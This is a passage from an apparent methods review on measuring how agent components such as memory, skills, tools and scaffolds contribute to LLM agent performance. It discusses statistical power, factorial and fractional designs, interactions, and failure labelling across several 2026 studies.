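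Cheng and colleagues ran the agent on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at the lowest difficulty, with ten games per configuration. A win scores 100, and a loss scores according to how far the agent got.

| Configuration | Wins | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, reduced prompt | 3 of 10 | 70.4 |
| No memory, full prompt | 4 of 10 | 69.6 |
| Hand-written skills | 6 of 10 | 85.5 |
| Skills written from templates | 6 of 10 | 83.3 |
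| Hand-written skills and episodes | 6 of 10 | 82.1 |

The headline comparison is 3 wins against 6, which Cheng and colleagues fairly describe as "directional rather than statistically decisive". The two agents differ in more than their skills, because the one with 3 wins also had a reduced prompt. The comparison that isolates the skill layer is 4 wins against 6.

Adding episodes to the skills didn't change the number of wins. Cheng and colleagues describe the episode layer as saturated at this difficulty, but ten games are too few to establish that. They also didn't test episodes without skills, so they can't rule out overlap between the two layers, like the possible overlap between the hint and the scientist in the Minecraft study. Some overlap is likely, because both the sample episodes and the sample skills contain advice on fighting particular bosses.

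A separate experiment let agents move up a difficulty level after each win and retry after each loss. Agents that updated their memory between runs attempted levels 6 to 8, while those that didn't stopped at levels 2 to 4. This suggests memory may matter more in harder games. But the highest level an agent reaches also depends on how many attempts it gets, and the groups played different numbers of games.

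### How many games it would take

Cheng and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. If the memory and prompt made no difference and the nine wins fell at random among the 20 games, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). For 4 wins against 6, p ≈ 0.66. Even when Cheng and colleagues pooled all the configurations with skills (18 wins in 30 games) and without them (7 in 20), p was about 0.15.

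With ten games per configuration, the experiment had only about a 12% chance of detecting an improvement if skills doubled the win rate from 30% to 60%. An agent with skills would have needed to win 9 games to differ significantly from an agent that won 3.

The table shows how many games a team would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The range comes from different versions of the calculation, and the higher figure is the right one for Fisher's test.

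| True win rates | Games per configuration |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 42–49 |
| 40% and 60% | 97–107 |
| 50% and 60% | about 390–410 |

The middle row matches the skill layer's own contribution. Playing 107 games in each of two configurations would take about 285 hours at the median of 80 minutes per run, though a team could run many games at once. The bottom row may be the more realistic target, because a difference that stands out in a small experiment is often larger than the true one.

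Small neural networks make such experiments much easier. For *AlphaDefect*, Chen and colleagues tested each change on 1,000 games, using the same seeds for both versions of the network. Removing information the game engine had calculated for the network, such as how much damage each card would do, lowered the win rate by 8.3 points (p = 0.00002). Leaving out extra practice fights late in training raised the win rate by 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +4.6, so even 1,000 paired games can't rule out an effect of 3 or 4 points.

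A team that repeats the *AgenticSTS* experiment with a current model may also need a harder setting. Chen and colleagues cite results from October 2026 in which the best language models won up to 35% of runs at the game's highest standard difficulty. At the lowest difficulty, such models may win so often without memory layers that adding a skill layer could raise their win rate only slightly.

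## Testing every combination of an agent's components

The Battleship and card-game studies both left some combinations of layers untested. Liu avoided this by testing all 32 subsets of an agent's five components. Readers can use the published scores to work out what conclusions a smaller study of the same agent would have led to.

### An agent made of five blocks of text

Each component is a short block of instructions in the agent's prompt:

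- *Tools*: commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer.
- *Planning*: an instruction to plan how to gather information before each action.
- *Memory*: an instruction to keep track of confirmed facts and missing information.
- *Structured reasoning*: a fixed layout of evidence, gaps, reasoning and next step. The study's abstract lists retrieval instead, but the experiments used this component.
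- *Reflection*: an instruction to ask, after each result, whether it was useful and what to change.

The main experiments used Meta's Llama-3.1 models from 2024, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The agent could take up to four steps per question. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and the F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. GSM8K contains school maths problems. Liu ran most subsets only once, and repeated runs with ten random seeds only for the 8B model on HotpotQA.

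Over the ten seeds, the agent scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. This comparison favours tools alone because it includes the first seed, on which that subset was the best of the 32. Without that seed, the difference is still significant, but only just (p = 0.046).

On GSM8K, the 8B model solved 43% of problems with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, but 24% with all five components, which added memory and planning. Luck probably inflates the 43%, since it is the best of 32 single runs. But the model still scored 42% with every component except planning, so planning does seem to hurt on these problems.

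### What a smaller study would have concluded

The table shows how much each component changes the HotpotQA score when added to the bare model, to tools, and to the other four components. The changes are calculated from the published scores for a single seed.

| Component | 8B, alone | 8B, with tools | 8B, added last | 70B, alone | 70B, with tools | 70B, added last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
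| Tools | +0.237 | | +0.183 | +0.268 | | +0.276 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | −0.067 | +0.068 | −0.001 | +0.022 | −0.011 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.104 | −0.044 | +0.018 | +0.043 | −0.062 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | −0.072 | 0.000 | −0.022 | +0.072 | −0.057 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.080 | −0.003 | −0.031 | +0.030 | −0.033 |

A team that tested each component alone on the 8B model would probably keep tools, structured reasoning and memory. If their gains were additive, the agent would score 0.364. With all three, it scored 0.183, compared with 0.284 for tools alone.

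Removing components one at a time works better here. Dropping memory from the full set would raise the score from 0.210 to 0.254, and then dropping planning would raise it to 0.271. The team would stop there because any further removal lowers the score.

In the 70B results, each of the other four components raises the score when added individually to tools. These gains sum to 0.167, but adding all four together raises the score by only 0.003. Removing any one of the four from the full set raises the score, while removing all four lowers it slightly. Reflection seems to lower the score on its own and in the full set, but to raise it more than any other component when added to tools.

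Much of this may be chance, because repeating the 8B comparisons made most of the effects shrink:

| Added to tools, 8B | One seed | Ten seeds | p, ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | −0.104 | −0.006 | 0.68 |
| Planning | −0.080 | −0.011 | 0.37 |
| Reflection | −0.072 | −0.040 | 0.008 |
| Structured reasoning | −0.067 | −0.018 | 0.36 |
| All four | −0.074 | −0.056 | 0.02 |

Memory had looked like the most harmful addition but turned out to make almost no difference. One reason is that tools alone did unusually well on the first seed, which made every addition look harmful. Liu lists ten larger sets that include tools, and all ten scored lower on average than tools alone. Six of the differences are significant at the 5% level, but only two remain so after a standard correction for ten comparisons. The 70B results come from one seed, so the changes of sign in reflection's effect there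 may not be real.

### Main effects and a three-way interaction

Testing every combination lets researchers use all the data to estimate each component's effect. A component's main effect is the average score of the 16 subsets that include it minus the average score of the 16 that don't. For tools on the 8B model, this is 0.204 − 0.043, or about 0.162. The other main effects range from −0.033 for planning to +0.012 for structured reasoning.

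A three-way interaction is the change in the interaction between two components when a third is added. With tools present, structured reasoning and reflection each lower the score, and adding their separate losses gives an expected score of 0.145 for the two together. The agent scored 0.271 with both, so their interaction is +0.126. Without tools, the same interaction is −0.048. The three-way interaction is the difference between these figures, about 0.175, the largest interaction Liu reports.

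Its 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu presents the result as exploratory. Another reason for caution is that the interaction with tools present falls from +0.126 to +0.045 in the ten-seed averages.

Liu also fitted an equation to the 32 scores:

score = c + Σ wᵢsᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if component i is present and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is its effect. These six numbers explain 91.6% of the variation. Ten extra terms for pairs of components raise this to 93.7%, but make the equation worse at predicting subsets left out of the fit. Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently.

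That conclusion is too strong, because tools alone account for 86% of the variation. Among the 16 subsets with tools, the separate effects of the other four components explain only 37% of the variation. The unexplained part is about as large as the variation between seeds, so it could come from interactions or noise. The good overall fit mostly shows that an agent with tools beats one without them.

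Even the tools effect is hard to interpret. The tools component includes the command for submitting an answer, as Liu acknowledges, so an agent without tools also has no set way to answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the five Shapley values (each component's gain averaged over all orders) add up to 0.24, which is also the score of the agent with all five components. The agent with none of them must therefore have scored zero, but that score is a poor measure of its arithmetic.

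Liu suggests that components compete for space in the limited text a model can attend to. To check that length alone wasn't responsible, he replaced components with meaningless padding, and the score fell from 0.198 to 0.031 in one comparison. But agents without tools averaged 0.043, so the padding had probably replaced the tools too. A better test would have compared tools alone with tools plus padding. Attempts to find a mechanism inside the model failed, and Liu leaves the cause open.

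### Tests on newer models

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, from late 2025, scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five components. Liu tested eight subsets and reports that their scores were all within about a quarter of a point of each other. He also reports that memory lowered the score of one subset by 5%, which is too large a drop for that range. A newer model may already plan and check its work, so instructions to do so would neither help nor harm it.

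Components that give an agent new information can still interact strongly in a newer model. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translate 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They tested all eight combinations of three tools: a search of Lean's library, drafts from a smaller specialised model, and error messages from the Lean compiler. A translation counted as a success if it compiled and a language model judged it faithful to the original. The success rates, in per cent, were:

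| Other tools | Without compiler | With compiler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 61.25 |
| Search | 33.00 | 62.00 |
| Drafts | 24.50 | 58.75 |
| Search and drafts | 36.00 | 60.50 |

Search adds 13.25 points to an agent without any tools and 0.75 to one that has the compiler. Zhang and colleagues explain that the compiler's error messages make most searches unnecessary. The interaction is −12.5 points with a standard error of about 4.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Search also adds less in log-odds when the agent has the compiler (0.03) than when it doesn't (0.69). The main effect of search is 6.8 points, which is more than 6 points from its effect in either case.

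The baseline is imperfect because the agent without tools answered in a single attempt, while all the others could work in steps. Adding the first tool therefore also lets the agent revise its answer. The chance to revise probably explains little of the gain from search, because search still adds 11.5 points to an agent that already has drafts.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) measured the effects of single components on still newer models, using a programming benchmark. Specialised sub-agents added 5.91 points for Qwen3.7-Max, and a registry of tools added 4.57. These separate gains don't show whether using both would add 10 points or 6.

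### Swapping the model behind a module

Yang and colleagues also ran every combination in their benchmark, CapaBench, but they switched each module from a default Llama model to the model under test instead of removing it. They tested nine models on more than 1,500 tasks. The table gives results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the Shapley values in percentage points:

| Task | Llama in all modules | Claude in all modules | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
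|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 18.0 | 83.4 | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 |
| Theorem proving | 5.5 | 85.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
| Operating system | 1.0 | 60.8 | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |
| Robot cooperation | 8.9 | 92.6 | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 |

The 44.2 points for action mean that Claude carries out the steps of a maths solution far better than Llama. A hint or a notebook gives the agent something it didn't have, whereas a swap compares two ways of doing a job the agent does anyway. The small values for reflection may therefore mean only that Claude and Llama reflect about equally well.

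Swapping has a practical advantage, because every combination still runs, whereas Rakhsha and colleagues had to leave out two of theirs.

The values depend on the default model. In an early version of the study, Yang and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default on the robot tasks and checked whether pairs of tested models kept the same order. For reasoning, 92% of pairs did, but for reflection only 58% did, where chance would give 50%.

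Agents built from different models' modules, chosen using these values, beat the best single model on four of the seven kinds of task, tied on two and lost on maths, with 83.8% against 86.6% for Qwen2.5-32B. The values were useful for choosing modules but predicted the mixed agents' scores poorly. If each module came from the model with the highest value for it, simple addition would predict 96% on maths and 63% on online shopping, where the mixed agent scored 43%.

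*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared removing agents with replacing them, in teams that ran on GPT-5.4. It measured how evenly importance was spread across the team, on a scale where 1 means that all agents matter equally. On Minecraft crafting tasks with one agent coordinating the rest, removing agents gave a score of 0.58, and replacing them with a weaker model gave 0.93. The score for removal was lower because a team can't work without a coordinator, though a less capable model can often fill that role.

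To improve a team of agents, Lu and colleagues rewrote one agent's prompt. The average success rate was 44.2% when they picked the agent by the effects of removal and 48.0% when they picked it by the effect of a better prompt.

### A fitted model for each question

Interactions can also arise in training. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, asked whether a model learns reasoning and tool use less well when it learns them together. They compared six variants: the untrained base model, one trained only on its reasoning text, one only on its tool commands, one on both, and two hybrids that switch between separately trained models. Each variant answered every question 50 times.

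For each question, they wrote the log-odds of a correct answer as the sum of three main effects and three pairwise interactions. Six variants give six equations for these six unknowns. With L for a variant's log-odds, solving them gives

reasoning–tool interaction = L(both) − L(reasoning) − L(tools) + L(base).

The hybrids cancel out, leaving the ordinary two-factor interaction on a log-odds scale. This interaction was negative for most questions, which Li and colleagues interpreted as interference.

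The interaction can also be negative when either skill alone is enough to answer a question. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and each specialised model 90% of the time. With no interaction, the model trained on both skills would score 99.7%. If it scores 95%, the interaction is strongly negative, even though the model outperforms both specialists. Li and colleagues found that negative interactions were concentrated on questions that could be solved with either skill alone, as one would expect.

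The model has as many unknowns as equations, so it fits any results perfectly and the fit can't be used to test it. The paper's training experiment is better evidence of interference. Storing the two skills in separate sets of parameters raised a small model's average score on seven benchmarks from 0.336 to 0.399. A single shared set of the same total size did no better than ordinary training.

### What a complete design costs

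Testing every combination of ten components, each either on or off, takes 1,024 configurations, which may leave no budget for repeats. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crossed six factors, some with three settings, and ran each of the 144 configurations once. Liu's results changed between one seed and ten, which shows how misleading a single run per configuration can be.

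To measure main effects, though, a complete design needs fewer runs than testing each component separately, because every run helps estimate the effect of every component. In the card game, a team needed 107 games in each of two configurations to detect a rise in the win rate from 40% to 60%. Testing five components separately against a shared baseline would take six configurations and 642 games. Playing seven games with each of the 32 combinations would take 224 games, and each main effect would compare the 112 games with a component to the 112 without it. Detecting an interaction of 20 points would take about four times as many games.

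A fractional design reduces the number of runs further by testing only chosen combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of five choices in training small language models, ran the 16 of 32 combinations that switch on one, three or all five of them. These runs keep every main effect separate from every pairwise interaction, but they mix each pairwise interaction with the interaction among the other three choices.

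Selecting the same half from Liu's 8B results on HotpotQA shows what a team would gain and lose:

| Effect | All 32 subsets | Half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.162 | +0.158 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.012 | +0.003 |
| Reflection | +0.006 | +0.004 |
| Memory | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.033 | −0.051 |
| Planning–memory interaction | +0.018 | +0.067 |

Testing only half the combinations preserves the signs of the main effects and roughly their sizes. But the estimated planning–memory interaction is nearly four times too large, because it also includes the three-way interaction of tools, structured reasoning and reflection. A team that tested only half the combinations would attribute to planning and memory an effect that comes mostly from the other three components.

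Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, tested eight of the 16 combinations of four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. Eight averages are too few to determine an overall mean, four main effects and six pairwise interactions, which make 11 quantities. Two of the additions run the same check on the file, one when the agent asks for it and the other when the agent tries to finish, so their effects may well overlap. The usual half design can't separate this overlap from any interaction between the other two additions, document search and memory.

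Removing one component at a time takes even less computation. Lu and colleagues found that it often ranked agents similarly to the Shapley value while using between a twelfth and a half of the tokens. It worked badly on office tasks where two agents had the same role, because removing either one made almost no difference, as in the archive example where either a password or a location was enough.

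A team that suspects such overlap can start with a half design and run the other half only if a pairwise interaction looks large enough to matter. In Liu's data, running the remaining 16 subsets would have separated planning and memory from the other three components.

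## How the value of a skill changes with the model and scaffold around it

The components in Liu's 32 combinations were blocks of written instructions. Developers now package such instructions as skills, reusable files that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of work. The reported gain from a skill is usually measured with one model in one scaffold. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, tested whether such gains persist when the model or the scaffold changes. One 18-word skill added 66.2 points in the simplest scaffold but 2.2 points in a scaffold that let the agent correct its errors.

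### Five factors and 0.9 million runs

The study varies five things:

- *Tasks*: 1,872 test tasks from nine benchmarks. They include factual questions, questions about a supplied passage, spreadsheet edits, programming, mathematics and office procedures.
- *Models*: the small Qwen3.5-9B, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.
- *Skills*: no skill, or a skill from one of three methods. Direct writes a skill in a single call. SkillOpt revises it repeatedly to raise the score on training tasks. Trace2Skill draws lessons from records of successful and failed runs.
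- *Scaffolds*: four levels, described below.
- *Budgets*: three limits on text, turns and time, which the study varies only for the two middle scaffolds.

Each scaffold adds one mechanism to the one before:

1. The *minimal* scaffold gives the agent the benchmark's own prompt.
2. The *interface* scaffold adds a fixed format for answers or tool calls.
3. The *feedback* scaffold reports errors to the agent and allows up to three retries.
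4. The *reflection* scaffold asks for one revision, without telling the agent whether its answer was right.

Because each scaffold adds to the previous one, comparing them can't show what reflection would add without feedback. The study uses a factorial design for models, skills and scaffolds, running all 64 combinations three times on every task, for a total of nearly 0.9 million runs.

Qwen3.5-9B built the skills from separate training tasks, and all four models then used the same unchanged files. Trace2Skill starts from a short skill written by a person and replaces it only if the new version does better on a few validation tasks. On most benchmarks the new version didn't do better, so the "Trace2Skill" skill there is the human-written one, as with the 18-word skill.

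In every comparison, Jin and colleagues run the same tasks with and without a skill, keep everything else fixed, and subtract the scores task by task. This pairing reduces chance error, as it did for the Minecraft results. It also shows which tasks changed from failure to success or the reverse, which can't be seen from the two averages alone.

### A gain that was only a matter of format

The 18-word skill is for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about a supplied passage. It is an instruction to use only the passage and give the shortest answer the agent can find there. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results in per cent. The first three rows use the benchmark's own rule, which requires an exact match with a reference answer. The last two use a looser rule that accepts any response of up to 100 words containing the correct answer.

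| | Minimal | Interface | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, no skill | 10.7 | 36.6 | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| Exact match, with skill | 76.9 | 55.0 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| Gain from the skill | +66.2 | +18.4 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Correct answer present, no skill | 96.1 | 95.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Correct answer present, with skill | 96.6 | 96.3 | 95.3 | 94.7 |

One question is which company won a contest for a free advertisement during Super Bowl 50. In the minimal scaffold, the model answers in a full sentence and scores zero without the skill, but answers "Death Wish Coffee" and scores full marks with it. The interface scaffold also includes an instruction to give a short answer, and there the model gives the same answer without the skill.

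Jin and colleagues call this gain absorbed, because the scaffold now does what the skill did. The case resembles the archive example, where either the password or the file's location was enough. The skill alone adds 66.2 points, moving from the minimal to the feedback scaffold adds 67.9, and the two together add 70.1, so the interaction is −64.0. The interaction remains when gains are measured in log-odds, where the skill's gain falls from 3.3 to 0.1.

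Under the looser rule, the model already gave the correct answer in 96.1% of its responses without the skill, and the skill raised that figure by half a point. Almost all of the 66.2-point gain therefore came from the form of the answer, not from supplying missing knowledge or correcting poor reading.

When the model has the skill, the interface scaffold lowers its score from 76.9% to 55.0%. This scaffold accepts an answer only between two markers, which the model often leaves out. The feedback scaffold prompts the model again when the markers are missing, which explains most of the recovery to 80.8%.

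Format also explains much larger patterns in the data. Averaged over all models and skills, the best scaffold scores 44.3 points higher than the minimal one on SQuAD by exact match, but only 2.1 points higher by the looser rule. On Hotpot Context, a version of HotpotQA that supplies the passages, the gain falls from 48.2 points to zero. But on Amazon SOP, a benchmark of aircraft inspection procedures, it falls only from 48.0 to 46.3 points, and Jin and colleagues attribute about half the gain to clearly substantive repairs.

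The looser rule gives slightly too much credit, because a response can contain the right answer and also contradict it. When the researchers read samples of the answers that only this rule accepted, they judged more than 90% of the credit to be deserved. Format also matters, because a program that expects a company's name can't use a paragraph, so a developer without a strict interface should keep the skill.

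*What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026), which computes Shapley values for the parts of a skill, defines a skill's value only for a given agent, set of tasks and metric. In the SQuAD results, for example, changing only the metric reduces the skill's value from 66.2 points to 0.5.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) give the common advice that developers can remove a skill if its gain is negligible, because the agent probably already has the behaviour. This advice is sound as long as the agent stays the same. But if the behaviour comes from the scaffold, a team that removes the skill and later simplifies the scaffold could lose most of its score.

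### Rescued and preserved gains

A scaffold can also repair damage that a skill causes. In Hotpot FullWiki, where the agent must search Wikipedia to answer questions, Qwen3.5-9B with the Direct skill kept sending malformed search commands until it ran out of turns. In the interface scaffold, the skill lowered its score by 22.0 points, from 25.9% to 3.9%. The feedback scaffold reported each malformed command as an error, and there the skill raised the score by 1.7 points. Jin and colleagues call this a rescue. Of the 221 runs that changed from failure to success, 215 had received such an error message.

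A team that tested the skill only in the interface scaffold would conclude that its advice was bad. With feedback, the advice looks nearly harmless, though a 1.7-point difference is too small to call it useful. The large loss came from how the model wrote its commands, so it is weak evidence about whether the skill's search strategy was good.

In the third pattern, a skill's gain stays about the same across scaffolds. UCSB SOP tests whether an agent follows procedures, such as checking a condition before it makes a payment. Without a skill, Qwen3.5-9B sometimes makes the payment when the condition isn't met. The software accepts the payment without an error, so the feedback scaffold has no error to report. The SkillOpt skill adds the missing check and raises the score by 13.5 points in the minimal scaffold, 15.2 in the interface scaffold and 13.3 in the feedback scaffold.

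Even this gain shrinks to 3.6 points in the reflection scaffold. The published averages imply that reflection raised the score without the skill from about 53% to 59% and lowered the score with the skill from about 66% to 63%. The gain also depends on the model. In the first three scaffolds, the same skill added between 1 and 7 points for the other three models.

The payment and the malformed search differ in whether the agent's environment reports an error. To test how much this matters, Jin and colleagues took the runs that Qwen3.5-9B failed in the interface scaffold and sorted them by whether the record contained an error signal. They then checked how many of the same tasks the model completed in the feedback scaffold:

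| Benchmark | Failures with an error signal | Failures without one |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 76.9% | 1.3% |
| Hotpot Context | 63.5% | 1.8% |
| Hotpot FullWiki | 24.2% | 1.5% |
| Spreadsheet edits | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| UCSB SOP | 4.0% | 10.6% |

Error feedback makes a large difference on the first three benchmarks and little or none on the others. On the programming benchmark, the agent saw an error in at least 70% of runs but corrected at most 2% of them, because the test results didn't show what to change. On spreadsheets, it corrected about two thirds of the errors, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook. The feedback scaffold supplies both an error message and extra attempts, so these figures don't show how much each contributes.

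### How common the patterns are

There are 96 combinations of a skill, a model and one of the eight main benchmarks. (The programming benchmark is left out because its test environment differed between models.) Jin and colleagues sorted them by comparing the skill's effect in the minimal and feedback scaffolds, and ignored differences of less than 5 points:

| Pattern | Combinations |
|---|---|
| No effect of 5 points in either scaffold | 45 |
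| Gain absorbed | 18 |
| Gain preserved | 12 |
| Harm that feedback didn't repair | 11 |
| Harm rescued | 4 |
| Other changes | 6 |

All 18 absorbed gains come from SQuAD, Hotpot Context and Amazon SOP, the benchmarks where some configurations scored almost zero, so a floor effect distorts comparisons. Absorption may be much rarer where the grading is less strict about format. Large rescues occurred only with Qwen3.5-9B. The other two rescues, both with Sonnet 4.6, removed losses of only 5.6 points. The researchers set the 5-point threshold by convention, not from the variation between repeated runs, so some combinations near the boundary may be in the wrong group.

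Jin and colleagues also tested more generally whether the effects of model, skill and scaffold add up. For each benchmark, they fitted one equation with a separate effect for each model, skill and scaffold, and another that also included an adjustment for each pair. They left out one of the 64 configurations at a time and predicted its score from the rest. On average, the additive equation explained 72.9% of the variation in the left-out scores, and the equation with pair adjustments explained 81.2%. The pair adjustments improved the predictions on seven of eight benchmarks (p = 0.0078).

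The equation with pairs has 37 adjustable numbers and the additive one has 10, but Liu's results showed that more numbers don't guarantee better predictions of left-out scores. The test is therefore good evidence that some factors interact. Because it adds all the pairs at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from interactions between skills and scaffolds and how much comes from other pairs, such as a model that does badly with one answer format. The additive equation's 72.9% also means that treating the effects as separate is often a reasonable first guess.

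### When the model or the tasks change

The worst failure in the study came from a SkillOpt skill for Hotpot Context. In the interface scaffold, GPT-5.6-sol answered 62.0% of the questions correctly without the skill and 13.6% with it. The skill led the model to fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts. A correct answer was still present in 74.1% of its responses, compared with 76.8% without the skill. With the feedback scaffold, the score was still only 12.2%, because the field was properly filled in and triggered no error.

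Jin and colleagues present this as overfitting to Qwen3.5-9B, the model for which SkillOpt had optimised the skill. However, their tables show that the skill also lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score, from 59.3% to 44.0% in the same scaffold. It changed Sonnet 4.6's score by +2.0 points and Sonnet 5's by −0.4. The skill may instead have been poor from the start, and GPT-5.6-sol may have followed it in an especially damaging way. The skill also harmed Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.6-sol differently. Under the looser rule, Qwen3.5-9B still lost 14.5 points, so it found fewer correct answers, while GPT-5.6-sol lost only 2.7.

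The value of skills from other sources varies too. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the skills supplied with 87 tasks to three models in three scaffolds. The skills raised the average success rate in all nine pairings, by between 4.6 and 19.5 points. GPT-5.5 gained 11.9 points from a baseline of 42.2% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and 19.5 points from a baseline of 24.1% in OpenCode. The smaller gain in Codex could be partial absorption, though the 7.6-point difference between the gains would have a standard error of about 6 points if the runs were independent.

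The study also reports that on 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped in some pairings and hurt in others. This count probably overstates the problem, because each task had only three runs per condition. If skills made no difference to a task and every pairing passed it half the time, chance alone would produce at least one gain and one loss in about 95% of cases. The result on an exam-scheduling task looks more convincing. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. The skills recommended integer programming, which the model struggled to implement. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills and scaffold, and in one of them it switched to a simpler method when its solver stopped.

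*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) retested model-written skills for spreadsheet work in two other scaffolds. The skills added only 0.4 points on average, and their effect differed greatly between models.

A skill's measured value also depends on the choice of tasks. In the mathematics benchmark that Jin's team used, one answer option recurs in 53 of the 124 multiple-choice questions and is correct whenever it appears. Trace2Skill learned this pattern from the training questions. Its skill raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on those 53 questions from 11.2% to 71.5% and lowered it on the other 71 from 52.7% to 43.7%. The overall gain of about 21 points came entirely from the questions with the recurring option, so it isn't evidence that the model got better at mathematics.

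### Labelling the failure first

If a gain depends so much on its surroundings, it may be better to start from the failures that remain. Jin and colleagues examined failed runs from the interface scaffold without a skill and gave each a label for its earliest decisive error. They fixed the labels, and the type of fix that each label called for, before they looked at whether any fix worked:

- *Procedural* failures, where the agent had the information but broke a rule or skipped a step, call for a skill.
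- *Execution* failures, such as a broken command, call for a better scaffold. So do actions on the wrong item and answers in the wrong format.
- *Capability* failures, such as a missing fact or a refusal to answer, call for a stronger model.

The table shows what percentage of Qwen3.5-9B's failures each change repaired. The larger budget gives the same agent more text, turns and time, and the stronger model is GPT-5.6-sol.

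| Type of failure | Failures | Simple rerun | Skill | Feedback scaffold | Larger budget | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 53 | 9.4 | 20.8 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 37.7 |
| Execution | 428 | 4.3 | 18.4 | 33.5 | 5.2 | 48.2 |
| Capability | 267 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 65.5 |

The rerun serves as a control, since some failures disappear when the same agent just tries again. For execution failures, the feedback scaffold's repair rate was 9.6 percentage points higher than the average of the other three changes, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 13.9. For capability failures, the stronger model's advantage was 64.5 points. For procedural failures, the skill's advantage was 3.8 points, with an interval from −5.7 to 14.5. The skill repaired 11 of these 53 failures, the rerun 5 and the stronger model 20, so labeling a failure procedural didn't reliably identify the best fix.

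The stronger model repaired the most failures of every type, so the failure labels are less useful for choosing the best fix. They may still help someone who can't change the model. Among the fixes that kept Qwen3.5-9B, the planned fix did best for execution failures and, by a small margin, for procedural ones.

The labels also add less information than they seem to, because nearly all the failures in most benchmarks are of one type. All 267 capability failures come from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and all 53 procedural failures come from UCSB SOP. The capability result therefore mainly shows that GPT-5.6-sol answers more factual questions correctly than a small model does. In the two benchmarks with several types of failure, the labels only slightly improved predictions of which fix would work.

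Search can sometimes supply the facts a model lacks, without a change of model. On SimpleQA, Qwen3.5-9B scored 5.0% without help and 6.3% with a skill made from its own training questions and answers. A human-written skill instructed it to request a search when it couldn't recall a fact. With no search available, that skill lowered the score to 2.0%, although it cut wrong answers from 263 to 45 out of 300. When the requests returned passages from the relevant sources, the score rose to 60.0%. The skill would have looked useless if judged only by its success rate without search. Passages supplied with every question raised the score to 72.0% without any skill, so most of the benefit came from the passages. A real web search would probably find the right passages less often.

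### How far to trust the labels

Jin and colleagues labelled only 2,225 of 3,939 failures, or 56.5%. The feedback scaffold fixed 16.8% of the labelled failures but only 5.4% of the rest, so the labelled failures alone overstate how often it repairs a failure. The researchers also dropped the labels for the mathematics benchmark after a second model, GPT-6-sol, agreed with them little more often than chance.

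One author then checked 200 of the remaining labels with the help of a language model. The check confirmed 119 of 120 SimpleQA labels, which a simple rule had assigned, but only 7 of 20 for spreadsheets and 3 of 15 for Amazon SOP. Outside SimpleQA, the original and checked labels still implied the same type of fix in 51 of the 63 cases that the author could decide. The labels therefore indicate the type of fix more reliably than they identify what went wrong.

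For each failure, Jin and colleagues checked whether one skill, the feedback scaffold, the larger budget or one other model would alone produce a success. Averaged over the possible choices of skill and model, none of the four changes did so in 59.7% of cases. A different skill might still work, or two changes together. On Hotpot FullWiki, for example, Qwen3.5-9B scored 25.9% in the interface scaffold, 24.0% with the SkillOpt skill, 26.8% with feedback and 34.9% with both.

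Other failures have several remedies. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, studied teams of agents in which one agent plans and instructs the rest. Researchers often analyse a failed run by searching its record for the decisive error, the one step whose correction would have led to success. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 cases that other researchers had labelled in this way and found 14 of the labels uncertain. In 9 of those 14, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own plan and mistakes.

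DoVer tests each suspected error by correcting it:

1. A language model divides the record into attempts, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carry it out.
2. For each attempt, it suggests which step went wrong.
3. It rewrites the plan or the instruction at that step.
4. The team continues from the edited step, with everything before it unchanged, and repeats this three times.

Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same failed run, so such a run has no unique cause to label. Choosing the earliest error doesn't solve this, because a later attempt might have been able to make up for it.

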